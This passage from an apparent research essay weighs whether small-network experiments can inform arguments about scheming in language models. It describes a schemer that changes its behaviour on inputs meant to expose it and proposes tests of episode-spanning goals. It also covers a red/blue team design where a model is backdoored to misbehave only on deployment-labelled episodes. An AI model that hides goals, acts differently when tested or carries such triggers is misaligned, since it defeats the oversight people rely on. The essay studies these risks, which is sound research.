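Results from one small task often fail to carry over to another. Ali's timing effect was absent in modular addition, where constant decay led to grokking five times faster than decay limited to part of training. It was also absent in a test of language-like commands, because the networks never reached the general solution under any schedule. Two closely related tasks, sorting and finding the smallest number, gave opposite results about which solution generalises. It would therefore be surprising if rates measured on shuffles applied to a language model's goals.

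Pretraining is a bigger obstacle, because a fine-tuned language model doesn't start from random weights. Researchers could include pretraining in the small test by first training a network on the shuffles BA and BB. The pairs solution would then need only one new list, while the step-by-step solution would still need two. A supporter who measures length relative to what the network already knows should forecast more pairs solutions, and Marty and colleagues likewise expect pretraining to reduce the penalty on complex solutions. This test would be more relevant to language models than one on untrained networks, though the network's prior knowledge would still be far simpler than a language model's.

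The gaps also differ in size. With 64 symbols, the two shortest solutions differ by 384 bits, while Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits. With eight symbols the difference is 24 bits, which is closer to that estimate, but the network is then so small that other influences may matter more.

The hardest difference to remove is that a shuffle network doesn't detect that it is being tested. Carlsmith points out that a schemer may change its behaviour on any input meant to expose it, and that researchers can't safely offer the input of most interest, a real chance to take power. He therefore proposes studying the parts of scheming separately, in models that have no reason to hide anything.

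One of his proposals could use the crossed design almost unchanged. Researchers would train agents on episodes of different lengths, before the agents understand that they are in training, and then test whether they care about anything beyond the episode. For example, an agent that collects gold coins might want coins in this episode or coins at any time. Both goals earn the same reward in training, so researchers would test whether the agent gives up some coins in this episode for more coins later. Supporters of the simplicity argument could forecast that the goal without a time limit has a shorter description and is therefore more common. Supporters of the speed argument could forecast what happens under a penalty on reasoning. They would still need to measure the length of a goal's description, perhaps from how quickly agents learn each goal separately.

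Carlsmith also suggests testing whether a goal survives further training. He cites a proposal by Hubinger and colleagues (2023) to train a model to behave badly only on episodes labelled as deployment, then give it ordinary training in being helpful and harmless. In a competitive version, a red team tries to build in such behaviour and a blue team tries to remove it without knowing the trigger. This would test Hubinger's claim that a deceptive goal persists once it has formed. It would provide less evidence about which goal training would have produced on its own, because the researchers put the behaviour there.
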